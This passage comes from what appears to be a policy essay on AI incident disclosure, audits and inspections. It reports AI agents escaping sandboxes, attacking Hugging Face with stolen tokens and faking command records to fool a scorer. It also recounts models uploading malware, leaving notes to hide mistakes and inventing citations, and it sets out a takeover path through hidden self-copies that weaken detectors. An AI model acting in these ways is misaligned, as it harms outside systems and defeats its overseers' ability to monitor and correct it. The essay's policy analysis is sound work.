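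OpenAI paused only part of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued.

In August, OpenAI said that its new controls would block access to the internet even if any one service were compromised. But on September 20, a model reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server, one of the machines that look up internet addresses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). That one server was apparently enough to give it access, perhaps because OpenAI had only started putting the controls in place.

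On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff had let the run continue. This time OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks, although Kitson mentions no harm to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI then stopped relying on blocking each route to the internet. Its most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web, so they can do research without a live connection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. Kitson reports that the models used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some escaped from their virtual machines by exploiting a series of bugs, and others sent signals between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing.

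These exercises are the best evidence that OpenAI was looking beyond its last failure, because in them it searched for escape routes that no agent was known to have used. Kitson adds that, according to the company, its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around the barriers, but that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about. OpenAI plans to keep the ban on live access only until it has developed stronger security, and will presumably decide for itself when that is.

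Work on faster shutdowns continued into November. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to decide. OpenAI's list of announcements, *Safety*, shows that the company introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on November 9. It had promised a similar tool 11 weeks earlier, so it followed through on at least one promise after the first wave of news coverage.

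Most of these measures are meant to contain agents, but the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests a broader change. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI acted on this internal warning before the public had used the model, which it had failed to do with the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

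OpenAI also wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents "early guidelines" and treats a full safety case, a complete argument from evidence about a system's risks, as an "aspirational north star". The company therefore has wide discretion over how much evidence is enough.

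The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to improve its monitoring, but OpenAI didn't change how it reported the findings to outsiders until a separate embarrassment over the German wiki prompted it to.

### Whether rivals acted before their own incidents

Anthropic quickly began looking for similar problems, and on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it published the results of a review of more than 141,000 evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

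OpenAI learned of a similar case the day before. Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In one test, the target's made-up name matched a real web address, according to OpenAI's account of outside evaluations.

OpenAI's search of its own records also turned up an earlier case of agents misusing Hugging Face's service. On May 26, more than six weeks before the main attack in July, agents in an unrelated run found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a relay to the rest of the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

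Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website across four separate runs. Four in 481 million is a poor measure of the risk of a badly configured test, because most of the transcripts presumably came from other settings.

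The incidents were only partly due to the setup, which The Next Web blames because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Correcting the setup would therefore not have removed the behavior it exposed. In Anthropic's defense, each incident involved a single copy of the model, which never tried to hide what it had done.

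Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, which is a stronger safeguard than an alert within 30 minutes. But both the classifier and the accompanying search of recent internal evaluations concentrated on escapes and configuration mistakes, rather than on models misusing web access they are supposed to have. That may be why the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police in July took two months to come to light.

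In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after finding more cases of this kind, some on government websites. It also planned to report more often on its models' behavior, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

A rival's incident seems to have been enough to make Anthropic search for problems of its own, but the company took the more disruptive step of cutting off live access only after it found some. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes August advice from Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". By that standard Anthropic could have cut off live access sooner, though OpenAI, which did have the incident, didn't announce offline training until October either.

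### The case against waiting for incidents

Learning from incidents works only if the first one is survivable. Suppose that one in 50 serious AI failures is catastrophic. If nine developers all learn from the first public failure, the chance that it is catastrophic is 2%. If each developer learns only from its own first failure, the chance that at least one of the nine failures is catastrophic rises to about 17%.

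A later failure may also be harder to see. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, isn't sure there will be another as clear. In the essay that Platformer quotes, Cotra describes how agents might go further, first by setting up copies of themselves that keep running inside an AI company without permission. The copies could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer models, while the company handed over more and more of its work to AI. In late August, Cotra thought the most advanced agents would probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027.

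Cotra wrote that the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is a judgment, and nobody can measure the distance. Agents may also be able to hide without having a reason to. The July agents reasoned openly, and they tampered with transcripts to try to fool a scoring program.

Still, Cotra is right that hidden activity inside a developer would be hard to discover. Outsiders are the first to notice more than half of ordinary breaches, but they would see no sign of agents that never left their developer's systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that by July 19 the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and that the independent investigation did not cover what they did there. Patel doubted that the agents had set up lasting copies of themselves, but thought the public evidence couldn't rule it out.

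A developer can learn these lessons without waiting for a disaster. OpenAI found weaknesses by attacking its own barriers, without harming anyone outside the company, and treating the late-May sighting as an incident would have taken little more than staff time. But a test result is still a private warning, with no customers or reporters asking about it. OpenAI heeded one when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, about two months after its most embarrassing public failure. Doing the same would be harder after several years without a public incident, with a rival about to release a competing model.

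## Disclosure rules and public ratings

OpenAI changed more in the four weeks after its July 21 announcement than in the six weeks of private warnings before the attack. Disclosure rules are meant to create that kind of public pressure deliberately. They require either the organization or a regulator to publish the organization's failures, which gives managers a reason to fix problems first.

### How the threat of publicity works

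The threat of disclosure works only if somebody finds and records the failure. The news also has to reach people who understand it and can hurt the organization in response, for instance by buying from a competitor, selling their shares or quitting. Managers have to see this coming early enough to act. A poor hygiene grade in a restaurant window may send diners next door, but the same grade in a prison canteen wouldn't drive anyone away, because the prisoners can't eat anywhere else.

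The decision rule can include this threat. If r is the chance that a failure becomes public, and K is what the publicity would cost the company on top of its share of the damage, a check is worth running when

c < p × q × (s × L + r × K)

In the earlier example, the $2 million monitor was worth $1 million a year to a company that bore 10% of the loss. Suppose a failure that became public would also cost the company $200 million in lost business. If one failure in ten becomes public, the monitor is worth $1.2 million a year, so the company will skip it. If a disclosure rule raises that to six in ten, the monitor is worth $2.2 million a year, and the company will run it.

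### Naming one workplace to warn the others

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, can inspect only a tiny share of workplaces each year. In May 2009 it told most of its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in a few regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) tre ​ats this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If nearby workplaces later behave differently in the two cases, the publicity is the likely cause.

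After an OSHA press release, violations fell by 73% at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Injuries fell too. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) cites research in which an OSHA inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. That number is uncertain, because Johnson's 2017 draft contained the same 73% estimate but put the equivalent at 40 inspections or more. Both figures suggest that a press release is a much less expensive way to improve compliance than extra inspections, but OSHA can issue one only after an inspector has found something to report.

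Some companies evidently feared the publicity. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, company lawyers told a former director of OSHA that their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine. Starbucks stopped buying from one flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized the manufacturer's violations.

The effect depended on how much power workers had. After a neighbor's press release, companies improved substantially where unions were strong, even if their own staff weren't unionized, but didn't improve at all where unions were weak. Johnson argues that workers with bargaining power could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay, so employers made improvements before that could happen. Leading AI researchers have some of this power without a union, because rivals would hire them. But they can use it only if they hear about a failure and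 think it's serious.

Investors can apply pressure too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made mining companies that file with the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already on a government website, so the law changed who was likely to see them without making anything new public. This makes it unusually useful to researchers. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC. Anything that affected every mine, such as tougher federal inspections, should have shown up in both groups.

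Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that the study covered 151 mine owners that file with the SEC. At their mines, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other group, and injuries fell by 13%. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* adds that investors reacted more strongly to bad news in a financial filing than on the government's website. When a company reported an "imminent danger order", which follows an especially serious breach, its mutual-fund ownership fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website.

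The mines also became 0.9% less productive, which is a reason to believe the improvement was real, since a company that had only improved its paperwork would probably not have lost output. The study suggests that where AI developers report an incident matters too. Investors may worry much less about an incident described on a research blog than about the same incident in a securities filing.

### Restaurant grades and breach letters

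The best-known study of public ratings has held up less well. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined the fall in illness with more data. They found that the original comparison had credited the grades with the end of a huge salmonella outbreak, which had hit Southern California before the grades came in. Hospital admissions were bound to fall as the outbreak ended. Other counties in the region that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

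Higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of clean kitchens than a fall in illness would have been, because an inspector who knows that 89 points is one short of an A may be tempted to find one more. OSHA reduced this problem by not announcing its penalty cutoff, which made it harder for a company to bargain its fine down to just below it. The grades that experts give AI developers are easier to influence than restaurant scores or OSHA fines, because they depend partly on how much each company chooses to publish.

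Breach notification laws, which make companies tell people when someone has stolen their data, seem to have reduced identity theft slightly. California's law took effect in 2003, and other states followed at different times. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used these differences in timing in a 2011 study of identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft due to breaches by 6.1% on average. The true effect may be a little larger, because people who get a warning letter are probably more likely to notice a theft and report it.

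The result was modest partly because many recipients can't do much to the company that lost their data. Most of the people in Equifax's files had never chosen Equifax, so they couldn't take their business elsewhere. They could watch their accounts or freeze their credit, which protects them but doesn't punish the company. A notification law may still make managers more careful, but it can't rely on customers to put the kind of pressure on companies that unions did in Johnson's study.

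### What AI developers have to report

AI developers face several new reporting laws, but most are narrow or not yet in force. The table applies each one to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | The July 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably not covered |
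| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Too early |
| EU AI Act | In force | A serious incident involving a powerful model on the market | Without undue delay | Doubtful |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill | Includes loss of control without any harm | 72 hours | Probably covered if it had been law |

California's law is the most important test because it was in force in July. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a report if a developer loses control of a model, or someone gains unauthorized access to its weights, and this causes death or bodily injury. It also requires one if a catastrophic risk, as the law narrowly defines it, leads to harm. Nobody has reported anything close to these harms from the Hugging Face attack.

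The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This provision fits the incident more closely, because agents faked records of their commands, and ExploitGym tested hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the faked records were meant for a scoring program and never reached its monitors. A regulator could answer that hundreds of agents had just attacked another company without supervision. The developer is the first to judge whether the deception meets this standard, and one that prefers not to report has a respectable argument that it doesn't.

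SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the attack, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI has a commercial reason as well as a safety one, because it already publishes incidents and a stronger law would make its rivals do the same.

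Even when SB 53 applies, the public may not learn much. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information. This will be hard to do well because few companies train models this large, and any useful detail could identify one of them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences a report will have. Customers, investors and most employees won't see the reports, so the pressure has to come from officials.

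New York's law would probably have led to the same result in July had it been in force. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). One important difference, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, is that New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, so it could still clarify which incidents count. Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

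In July, OpenAI announced the attack a day after realizing that its agents were responsible, well within any of these deadlines, so speed was not the main problem. A deadline would have mattered more for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had recorded by August 12 but did not report to the Australian agency until September 10. A 15-day limit would have expired by August 27. But SB 53 probably didn't cover that breach either. Even if it had, its reporting rules would have required OpenAI to notify an office in California, but not the victim.

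The EU's rules on reporting incidents may not cover the July breach of Hugging Face. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. But the duties begin only once a model is on the market, and an internal research model carried out most of the July breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

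The public model GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5% of the agents involved, so the AI Office could still argue that OpenAI had to report Sol's part in the attack. But it would be odd if the duty to report a break-in by about 700 agents depended on the few running a released model.

### A federal bill that would have caught the first warning

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, the act would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if it caused no harm. The author thinks this would cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, but wants the sponsors to say so explicitly.

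On that reading, the bill might have mattered well before the attack. After disallowed internet access was noticed in late May, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide within days whether it was a reportable loss of control. Even a decision not to report would probably have involved a lawyer, a manager and a written reason, and the leaders who handled the July 5 response would have been more likely to know about the earlier access.

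The bill has weaknesses too. A report would need to give only the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use, unless regulators later asked for more. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face would require developers to publish the instructions their engineers gave and the actions their agents took. This would let outsiders check a company's account, but the records might contain working attacks and other people's passwords, so someone would have to remove those first.

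The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Canary Institute warns in its post that if a court later struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules might survive, leaving developers subject to neither the federal duties nor the state rules. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them included incident reporting.

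Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research center at Georgetown University, published *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) a week after the announcement. She argued that no existing policy aimed at the risks of advanced models would have required OpenAI to tell the public or even a government about the attack. She blames this on rules that focus on a model's release, when the most capable models are already in use inside the companies that made them.

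Toner is right about public disclosure, and the evidence mostly supports the claim about governments too, apart from the uncertainty over deception in California's SB 53. The law does require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But an assessment describes what might go wrong, so a developer could send one without mentioning that agents had been leaving each other notes since May.

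Ordinary breach notification laws generally apply to whoever holds the personal data. If the agents had copied customers' records, Hugging Face might have had to notify those customers, but the company whose agents broke in would not have had to.

### What OpenAI chooses to publish

For now, the public learns more about OpenAI's incidents through the company's own policy than through any law. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, along with six reports. None described anything as serious as the Hugging Face attack, and California law probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report any of the incidents.

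Some disclosures were still informative. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had left many notes telling its future self to hide mistakes, including the instruction "Be transparent only if asked". In another case, a model had solved a problem with its own code but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded a file and cited that. According to Forlini, the earliest known example of this dates from October 2025, almost a year before OpenAI published it.

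These are near misses, which the laws mostly ignore and other developers could learn from. A rival that read about the invented citation could check its own models for the same behavior in an afternoon. But OpenAI decides what to include, and it has the most reason to leave out the most embarrassing incidents. OpenAI says it wants to work with other developers and regulators on a more objective standard, which would help if the standard were binding.

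### When a duty to report rewards not looking

Government inspectors found the violations described in the OSHA press releases and issued the citations in the mining study, so a company couldn't avoid the publicity by not looking for violations. The AI laws depend on developers to discover their own incidents, so a developer that never looks may never have to report anything. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes wording under which New York's 72-hour period begins once the developer has determined that an incident occurred.

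Companies that are free to keep quiet already have weak reasons to look for intruders, and a duty to report can weaken them further. Suppose the $2 million monitor stops half of all failures and detects the other half too late to stop them. Without the monitor, only the one failure in ten that outsiders trace to the developer becomes public, compared with five in ten if the developer has the monitor and must publish what it finds. If each public failure costs $200 million in lost business and the yearly chance of a failure is 2%, installing the monitor under a duty to publish raises the expected cost of publicity from $400,000 a year to $2 million.

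The extra $1.6 million is more than the $1 million the company saves by stopping half of the failures, so it would be better off without the monitor even if the monitor were free. In general, monitoring reduces the amount of bad publicity only if

1 − q < r

where r is the chance that outsiders trace a failure the company missed. With r at 10%, the monitor would have to stop more than 90% of failures.

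OpenAI hasn't behaved as this example predicts, but it did most of its searching for incidents and most of its publishing after the Hugging Face attack, when disclosing one more incident probably did less damage to its reputation and staying silent had become riskier. A developer with no publicly known incidents has more to lose by searching for them.

The most direct remedy is to require monitoring as well as reporting. Skipping the monitor would then be a fairly clear violation in itself, because a regulator could establish whether ExploitGym had a monitor much more easily than whether faked records showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

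SB 53 already contains part of such a duty. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use. A company that wrote "we monitor every evaluation" into its framework would break the law if it failed to monitor one. Companies could easily avoid this by writing vaguer commitments. Toner's proposal, under which developers would run the usual pre-release safety tests on their best internal models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, whether or not they planned to release them, leaves less room for vagueness.

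A monitoring duty can also lead developers to build monitors mainly to satisfy the rule. A developer could, for example, set the alert threshold so high that the monitor hardly ever raised an alert. The Canary Institute's post points out that if developers must report every escape to the government, they will try to make escapes stop. The model may lose its tendency to attempt escape, or it may learn to attempt it only when nobody is watching. The number of reports would fall in both cases.

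Another remedy is to reduce what companies lose by reporting promptly. AI regulators could waive penalties for developers that report early, much as the FAA does for pilots. In the example, monitoring would reduce the company's expected losses from publicity only if publicity after a prompt report cost it less than $40 million, a fifth of the usual $200 million. A government can't promise that, because customers may leave even if it waives its fines.

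It could keep the report confidential, as California does, but this removes the pressure that made publicity effective. A reasonable compromise would be a confidential report within days, so that officials can warn possible victims, followed by publication after a fixed delay of perhaps three months. The developer would have time to fix the problem and could describe the fix along with the failure. Its rivals and its own employees would still learn what had happened.

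Regulators could also start the reporting deadline when any employee first sees the behavior, rather than when the company makes a formal determination. Companies could then no longer gain time by delaying the determination, and managers would have a reason to make sure they hear about such sightings quickly. Some reports would turn out to be trivial, and regulators would have to accept them without punishing anyone. Under a 72-hour limit of this kind, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' disallowed internet access around the end of May.

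## Inspections, audits and independent investigations

Most incident-reporting laws rely on AI developers to find their own failures and decide which to report. Outsiders can check instead. Inspectors visit a site to see whether it follows the rules, auditors certify that it does, and investigators work out what went wrong after an accident. Researchers have tested inspections and audits in experiments. Investigations are harder to test, but they have a long record in transport.

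### What an inspector's visit changes

California's workplace safety regulator randomly picks some companies in high-injury industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't. After the inspections, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected employers cut jobs, lost sales or closed more often.

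Randomized inspections could plausibly have reduced injuries by anywhere from 2% to 18%. In its review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the US Department of Labor rates the evidence as moderate. The researchers had no list of the companies that were in the random draw for inspection but weren't picked, so they had to find similar companies themselves.

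A later study examined a federal program in which OSHA entered 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces in lotteries for inspection between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, the workplaces drawn had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. But inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces drawn and later visited about a quarter of the others, which would make the two groups look more alike. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

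An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. That works out to roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented on the 2023 estimate, or about $4,250 on the most cautious estimate from the lottery, 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection. Neither figure includes what employers paid to fix the hazards, but both are low for preventing an injury that keeps someone off work.

The benefit of inspections depends on where inspectors go. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate for some industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff already knew roughly which plants were the dirtiest and visited some of them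 ten times a year. In the researchers' simulations, inspections assigned by the staff reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist (2024). A regulator of advanced AI could easily visit every company it oversees, since there would be perhaps a dozen, but it would have more trouble deciding what to inspect. If a developer starts 10,000 runs a month and an inspector picks 20 at random, the chance of picking any particular run is 0.2%. An inspector who asked for a list of tests running without the usual hacking filters would have found ExploitGym at once, and could then have asked to see its monitor.

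### Who picks the auditor

Governments can get more checking done by making companies hire private auditors, but an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. For one important air pollutant, the engineers found 59% of readings above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported 7%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, when a proper one typically cost around $800, so many auditors evidently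 weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were among the closest to the engineers'.

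Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining the experiment.

The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the pollution limit barely changed. The worst polluters made most of the reductions because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, which gave them the most to fear from an honest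 audit.

A little arithmetic shows why it matters who picks and pays the auditor. Let V be the future business an auditor loses by reporting a violation, g the chance that someone catches a false report, and D what the auditor loses if caught. Lying pays when

V > g × D

Suppose a false report is worth $1,000 to the auditor (V) and being caught costs $4,000 (D). If the regulator catches 1% of false reports, the expected cost of lying is $40, so the auditor gains by lying. Catching 20% raises the expected cost to $800, which is still less than $1,000. If the plant no longer picks the auditor, V falls to zero, and even a 1% chance of being caught makes honesty the better choice. The plant could still offer a bribe, but if the regulator catches 20% of false reports, the bribe would have to be more than $800.

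Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, random assignment without repeat measurements would leave auditors free to take bribes, and a low fee would tempt them to skip the work. The bonus for accuracy probably helped, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

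### Nuclear plants that review each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review one another's plants. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching how people run and maintain it. INPO then grades the plant. It doesn't publish the grades, but the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare.

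The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). As the title suggests, the companies cared about their rivals' safety because another serious accident at any American plant might have turned the public against all of them.

Peer pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO understood the plant's problems well and had criticized its management for years, but it needed the regulator's power to get the company to act. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In Rees's account, the company's leaders left only after the shutdown, when INPO took its criticism to the board.

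American reactors ran at under 60% of their capacity around 1980 and at about 90% from the early 2000s, which suggests that companies were running them much better. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. INPO's reviewers and government inspectors also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

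AI developers depend on each other's safety to some extent, since one company's rogue agents can bring new laws for all of them. Engineers from a rival would also know what to ask about a sandbox or a monitor. But nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little to lose by showing each other their control rooms. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, and OpenAI would be very unlikely to let Anthropic's staff spend two weeks watching it train a model. A shared institute with its own reviewers might solve this problem if the reviewers couldn't go straight back to work for a competitor.

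### When a required check doesn't happen

Surgical teams can take a few minutes to confirm basic facts aloud with a checklist, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's version, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. A 2010 Dutch study of a longer checklist found a similar fall in deaths at six hospitals, with no such change at comparison hospitals.

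Ontario made its hospitals report publicly on their use of surgical checklists from 2010. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all their operations, but complications hardly changed. The death rate within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

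In a commentary published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely explanation was that surgical teams weren't really using the checklist. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing. If the checklist halved deaths whenever a team used it properly, Ontario's fall of about 8% would mean that teams used it properly in roughly one operation in six.

That calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because the earlier results may have been inflated. The first eight hospitals had volunteered, and their staff knew researchers were watching. Urbach's results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in deaths to a slight rise, so the checklist may have helped a little, but they make it very unlikely that requiring it halved deaths in Ontario.

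The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX showed the same gap between paperwork and practice, with far worse consequences. The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers do some of its certification work, because it can't hire enough specialists to do it all. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. The FAA once appointed such employees itself, but by the time of the MAX, Boeing was choosing them.

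The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. It relied on one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle at which the wings meet the air. Boeing made the system much more powerful late in development, but important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor triggered the system, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

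Comparing the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors would have been a cheap check, and Boeing added it after the crashes. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but in 2017 it discovered that the warning worked only on planes whose airlines had bought an optional display. It planned a fix for 2020 and didn't tell the FAA about the problem until after the first crash. The warning might not have saved either plane, but Boeing had known about the gap for more than a year.

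The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the MAX describes a 2016 survey by Boeing of its employees who did work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure. These employees depended on Boeing for their pay and careers, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants they audited. Congress later required the FAA to approve the people Boeing chooses for this work.

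Delegating certification to manufacturers can work. Major American airlines had only one passenger death in an accident between March 2009 and the first MAX crash, while manufacturers' employees were doing much of the certification. Delegation works less well when a company is in a hurry and the regulator has too few experts to notice what is missing.

A duty to monitor AI evaluations could likewise lead organizations to put a monitor on every run but have nobody read the alerts. A requirement for repeat measurements like those in Gujarat would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. An outside auditor could take these measurements by sending the monitor simulated attacks without warning. A similar test would probably have exposed Equifax's expired certificate.

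### Investigators with a right of entry

The NTSB, which investigated Uber's crash in Tempe, can open an investigation without a company's permission. Federal law lets its investigators enter an accident site, examine wreckage and inspect company records, and the agency can issue subpoenas. Manufacturers and airlines usually take part because investigators need their technical knowledge, but the NTSB writes the analysis. In April 2018, the agency removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after Tesla published details without the agency's approval.

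The NTSB can't fine anyone or order a company to change anything. It issues recommendations, which are influential mainly because people trust its findings. Federal law also keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information from investigators.

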